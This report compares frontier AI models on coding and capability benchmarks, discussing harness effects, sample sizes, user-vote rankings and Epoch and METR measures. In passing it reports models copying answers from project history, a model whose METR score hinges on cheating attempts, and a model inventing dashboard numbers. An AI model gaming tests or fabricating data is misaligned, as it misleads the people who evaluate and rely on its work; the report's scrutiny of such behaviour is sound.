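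To validate the setup, CAIS compared its results with the developers' published scores for the previous generation.

| Model | CAIS, Terminus-2 | CAIS, Codex CLI | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' figures, but Opus 4.6 leads by 6.2 points when both use Terminus-2. By the simple formula, that lead has a 95% interval of 1.1 to 11.3 points. If GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 shifted by the same amounts as their predecessors, Opus 4.7's 5.7-point lead in OpenAI's table would grow to about 16 points. Newer models may depend less on the harness, so this estimate is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

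These results also make copying a less likely explanation for Opus 4.7's lead on SWE-Bench Pro, though Opus 4.7 could behave differently from Opus 4.6, the model tested. Datacurve found that about a quarter of Opus 4.6's passes in its small sample used an answer from the project's history. If Anthropic's published score had relied on such copying, Opus 4.6 should have scored lower when CAIS hid the history, but it scored 3.3 points higher than Anthropic had reported. This inference assumes that CAIS applied its fixes to the Claude runs, as it says it did for the GPT-5.4 runs in Codex. Hiding the history also doesn't fix faulty tasks or prevent models from using answers memorized in training.

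The choice of harness affected smaller models' scores much more. GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% in Terminus-2 and 52.1% in Codex CLI, a gap of almost 15 points, compared with about 4 for the full GPT-5.4.

### SWE-rebench and fresh tasks

SWE-rebench limits memorization by regularly adding problems from recent GitHub activity. Users can choose a date range, and the leaderboard flags any model released after some of the tasks in that range were created. Some SWE-rebench task descriptions now also name the functions that the tests call, which addresses one of the faults OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro.

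Using only fresh tasks keeps the sample small, and the February 2026 set has just 57 problems from 46 projects. Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, and GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 62.8%. The leaderboard gives standard errors of 0.7 and 1.8 points for these scores, but they seem to cover only variation between repeated runs. With one attempt per problem, the standard error from a sample of 57 would be about 6 points, so the order of the top models could easily change with another month's tasks.

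On the same leaderboard, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored lower in their developers' harnesses than in SWE-rebench's own. Opus 4.6 scored 58.4% in Claude Code, about 7 points lower, and cost more than four times as much per problem. GPT-5.4 scored 4.5 points lower in Codex. According to SWE-rebench, these products sometimes ask a question or wait for confirmation, which ends an automated run before the model has produced any code. The test counts such runs as failures, although pausing is sensible when a programmer is there to respond.

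AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were both on the leaderboard later in the spring. According to TheWinCentral, a technology news site, GPT-5.5 solved 58.9% of the tasks at medium effort, at a cost of $0.98 per task, and 62.7% at xhigh effort, at $2.25 per task. The tasks had changed since February, so these scores don't show that GPT-5.5 was worse than GPT-5.4.

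TheWinCentral gives no percentage for Opus 4.7, but it reports that GPT-5.5 at medium effort solved more tasks than Opus 4.8 at high effort, and that Opus 4.8 scored nearly the same as Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 therefore probably beat Opus 4.7 as well, by an unknown margin. GPT-5.5 was also more consistent than GPT-5.4, scoring 51 against 39 for solving a task in all five attempts.

This is second-hand evidence, but it agrees with GPT-5.5's leads in the matched Terminal-Bench runs and on DeepSWE's newly written tasks. SWE-Bench Pro remains the exception, and the CAIS results suggest that OpenAI's and Anthropic's different harnesses don't explain why Claude does better there. The remaining explanations are memorized answers, faulty tasks, or a real Claude advantage at short repairs.

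### What users prefer

Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by the votes of users, who enter a request and pick the better of two unnamed models' answers. On April 27, four days after its release, GPT-5.5 at high effort ranked seventh for text and ninth for web development. Claude Opus models held the top places in most categories, including text, documents, search and code. By late May, GPT-5.5 ranked 16th of 67 in web development, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*.

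Ranks exaggerate small differences when many models are close together. If Arena's ratings are read with the Elo formula, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes, but several models can fall within that range. Several versions of Claude Opus can also take separate places. Arena tested GPT-5.5 at high effort, not the xhigh setting OpenAI used for its launch tables. Seventh place doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 was far behind, though none of this explains why Claude models were at the top.

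Voters can favor qualities that a test script doesn't measure, such as a clear explanation, an attractive page or a correct guess about what the user wanted. They can also favor a confident answer that is wrong, because they rarely have time to check the facts or run the code thoroughly.

*The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) describes a test at SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor and AI research firm, that shows how this can happen. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had to build a data dashboard, with an existing one as an example. Opus 4.6 reproduced the example's homepage, while GPT-5.5 left it out because nobody had explicitly asked for it. But GPT-5.5's data were much more accurate, and Opus 4.6 had invented many of its numbers. Someone choosing at a glance might well pick Opus 4.6, while a script that checked the numbers would score GPT-5.5 higher.

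Many of the firm's engineers had come to start projects with Claude and switch to GPT-5.5 in Codex for difficult problems and bugs. They found Codex better at reasoning about existing code but too literal, and sometimes too cautious about making changes. They also said that current models complete most everyday coding tasks, so their complaints were more often about style, design and speed. Pass rates don't measure these, which is a good reason to take developers' preferences seriously.

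SemiAnalysis had early access to GPT-5.5 through OpenAI but had previously used Claude for almost all its coding, so it could have been biased toward either company. Bugs in Claude Code may also have affected opinions of Claude. Anthropic found three that spring, one of which lasted from April 16, the day it released Opus 4.7, until April 20.

### Epoch AI's capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks on one scale, even when different models have taken different tests. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's general capability to its expected score. In its basic form the curve is

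expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* determines how steep the curve is. A benchmark near the top or bottom of its curve says little about which of two models is better, so a near-tie on a saturated test has little effect on the ranking.

Epoch AI listed these scores on September 1, 2026:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
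|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 154.6 to 158.4 |
| Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 154.1 to 157.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 153.3 to 156.6 |

GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 2.7 points. The best models had been gaining about 14 points a year, so the lead equals a little over two months of progress. The intervals overlap, but if the errors are independent, there is roughly a nine in ten chance that GPT-5.5 is really ahead. The result agrees with the Artificial Analysis index, although the two aren't fully independent evidence if they share some benchmarks.

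Epoch AI's list has no score for Mythos Preview. In May, *How good is Mythos?* estimated a score of 160.4 from Anthropic's published results and Epoch AI's code. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro and adding a few other tests raised the estimate to 161.5. Either figure would put Mythos Preview above GPT-5.5 and close to GPT-5.5 Pro, but the uncertainty is too large to establish the order.

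Anthropic had published a chart that put Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead of the trend. The chart included only Claude models and used Anthropic's own version of the index, which has a different set of benchmarks. Opus 4.6 scored about 152.5 on that version and 155.2 on Epoch AI's, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. The same analysis put Mythos Preview only one or two months ahead of the trend for models from all developers.

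### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of autonomous AI, measures the length of tasks that models can complete, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR first times skilled people on most of them, and the model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate and finds the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. A four-hour horizon means that the model has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person four hours, not that it works for four hours.

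As of its May 2026 update, METR had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7. It says its capacity is limited and an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. On May 8 it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

A time horizon for GPT-5.5 might not have been conclusive, judging by METR's later test of its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's estimate for that model was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). When a model often cheats, the way those attempts are scored can matter more than the difference between two generations of models.

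### GPT-5.5 in Anthropic's later system cards

Anthropic kept comparing its newer models with GPT-5.5, but only some of the scores came from matched tests. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores are the most useful, because Anthropic took GPT-5.5's result from the maintainers' leaderboard in May and ran its own test of GPT-5.5 in June. On OSWorld-Verified, it retested only its own models, and on OfficeQA Pro, it had no GPT-5.5 score from its own harness.

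### The models that followed

GPT-5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index for about five weeks. Opus 4.8 came out on May 28 and took first place, as a speaker noted the following week in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index, and GPT-5.5's score fell from 60 to 55 because the tests had changed. Opus 4.8 scored 56 on the new version and Fable 5 scored 60. GPT-5.5 still led Opus 4.8 by 12 points on DeepSWE, with a score of 70%, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*.

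Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that by July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 on the revised index at $1.04 per task, close to GPT-5.5's $0.99. Coding scores also rose quickly. Scale Labs lists Opus 5 at 98.0% on the hard set of SWE-Bench Pro V2, the successor to SWE-Bench Pro.

As of early December 2026, the leading public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Epoch AI put Fable 5.2 at 174 on the ECI in its November 11 newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, and reported six days later in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. That is about 15 points above GPT-5.5, a gain that would have taken 13 months at the earlier rate but took less than seven.
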